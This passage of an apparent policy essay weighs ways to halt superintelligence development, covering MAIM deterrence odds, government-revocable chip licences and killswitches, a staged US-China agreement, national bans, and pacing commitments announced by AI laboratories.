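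Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect MAIM to hold only for some years, until states agree on something more verifiable. Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could more easily see that line being crossed, but they would be enforcing something close to the limits in the MIRI draft.

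### Chips that other governments can turn off

The switches that Scher and colleagues suggested but left out of their draft could replace some bombing. Under joint licensing, a new AI chip would run for a fixed period and then stop unless several governments agreed to renew its license. If one of those governments broke the ban, the others could refuse to renew the licenses for its chips.

The longer the licence, the more computation a violator could still run after a refusal. The table gives the most that the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could run if their owner had renewed the licence just before the refusal.

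| Length of licence | Computing before the chips stop, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 7 days | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 6.2 × 10^25 |

Of these options, only a daily licence would keep a new training run below the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. But it would let the US or China shut down the AI in the other's hospitals and banks within a day, perhaps during a dispute over Taiwan, and a software fault could have the same effect. Longer licences would make such shutdowns rarer but allow larger violations.

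Mutual killswitches would work faster than waiting for a licence to expire, but the shutdown would be permanent, so nobody could undo a mistake. A government planning to build ASI could also secretly disable the switches in its own chips and then shut down its rival's.

The owner of a locked chip can also try to break the lock. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with nearly 2,000 strategic nuclear warheads, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Some analysts thought Ukraine could have gained working control of the warheads in about a year. A state with thousands of chips and good engineers could experiment on a few while the rest ran normally. Owners of existing chips could also decline to install a lock.

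Countries could instead keep their main data centres in a third country, which would confiscate or destroy the chips if the owner left the agreement. Western governments did something similar with money in 2022, when they froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, most of it in Belgium, within days of the invasion of Ukraine. They did this without using force, but the invasion continued, and other governments learned to be careful about where they keep their reserves. The United States and China would probably be even more reluctant to keep most of their computing power abroad. A small host would also have to resist pressure from the owner, which might send troops to recover the chips.

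### Agreement by stages

Governments might need less coercion if they trusted each other more. Appendix C of the MIRI draft describes how the United States and China could build trust in six stages, though Scher and colleagues call the scenario hypothetical and don't recommend it.

The first stage includes the promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, each government would give warning of large training runs and, once a year, confidentially tell the other about its most consequential AI systems, their purposes, and the locations and capacities of its data centres. The two governments would negotiate limits in the third stage and apply them in the fourth. In the fifth, the world would work on alignment, unemployment and the other obstacles to safe superintelligence, which it would build in the sixth.

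This approach eases the problem Hobbes described, because a government that is the first to keep a small promise doesn't lose much if the other side cheats. The annual reports would also make it harder to mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret ASI project. But a government could keep every promise in the first two stages and still build ASI, because neither stage limits training.

Progress through the stages might also be too slow. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and did not admit each other's missile inspectors until 1988. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years, the time between the hotline and the first limits. A result that takes 10^24 FLOP today could then be reached in a little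 over two hours on 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed.

Frightened governments can move faster. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union finished the partial nuclear test ban in under two weeks of talks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But they avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. An AI agreement could not avoid that dispute, because inspections are the only way to check its main limits.

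### National bans

A country can also stop its own laboratories without waiting for other countries. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Barrett reported that it would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* objected that this would make today's AI illegal.

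If it passed, the law could do a great deal with little force, because most of the leading laboratories are American and courts and police could close them without risking a war. It would also give other countries good evidence that Washington feared ASI. But it could affect foreign laboratories only indirectly, for example through American companies' operations abroad, and a Chinese laboratory could catch up within months. The British bill that Perrigo described has a similar aim and weakness. It would affect Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but Google could move the work to California.

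### Promises by laboratories

In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies announced their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk teams. These steps let outsiders see how fast Anthropic is moving but don't make it slow down.

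On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a new generation takes six months, the wait adds about 8%. Amodei also wants legislation. His principles include audits, resident evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

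The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reported that they want laboratories to agree on these limits and add safeguards before each step up, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They would therefore allow superintelligence in steps, whereas the MIRI draft forbids it.

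Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is right if each company judges its own safeguards, but if outsiders could reject those safeguards, the limits might hold a company back for years.

Limits on AI development could be based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. Suppose a model gives three correct words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

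Officials would have to keep lowering the MIRI draft's limit on FLOP as methods improved, but a limit on perplexity could stay the same, because a better model has lower perplexity even if it was trained on the same number of chips. However, satellites and power meters cannot measure perplexity, so inspectors would need access to the model itself.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He nevertheless sees drawbacks in basing a limit on this measure, because it covers only the first stage of training and not the reinforcement learning that follows. A laboratory could stop the first stage early and make the model more capable in the second, so the limit might simply push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

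The table shows what each measure would require.

| Measure | Who would have to obey | What they would have to do | Effect abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bill | Developers under American law | Not build superintelligence | Indirect, for example through American companies |
| British bill | Developers under British law | Not build superintelligence | Little |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve others | None |
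| OpenAI's proposed limits | Laboratories that agree to them | Show adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Only where foreign laboratories agree |

A company can also abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead. A law removes that temptation among companies in the same country, so laboratories that intend to keep their promises have good reason to want such a law.

### A state that refuses every offer

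American and British laws do not bind the rich country described earlier, which has 20,000 chips and no nuclear weapons. Its laboratories have made no commitments, and it can decline the first stage of an agreement as easily as the last.

Joint licensing would work best here. If the country had bought only locked chips and could not break the locks, other governments could end its training run by refusing to renew the licence. If it already owned unlocked chips, they could refuse to sell it more, but it could still reach 10^26 FLOP in 146 days. They could sabotage the run, though Abecassis expects this only to delay it. If the country rebuilt and tried again, other governments would again have to decide whether to bomb it.

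China would be harder to stop, because it is learning to make its own chips and could make them without locks. The United States already has millions of unlocked chips. If either country refused to stop, the other could use MAIM or threaten to join the race, and either response could lead to war.

Licensing also takes years to prepare. Manufacturers would have to develop secure locks and put them in every chip they sold, including chips for countries that nobody yet suspected.
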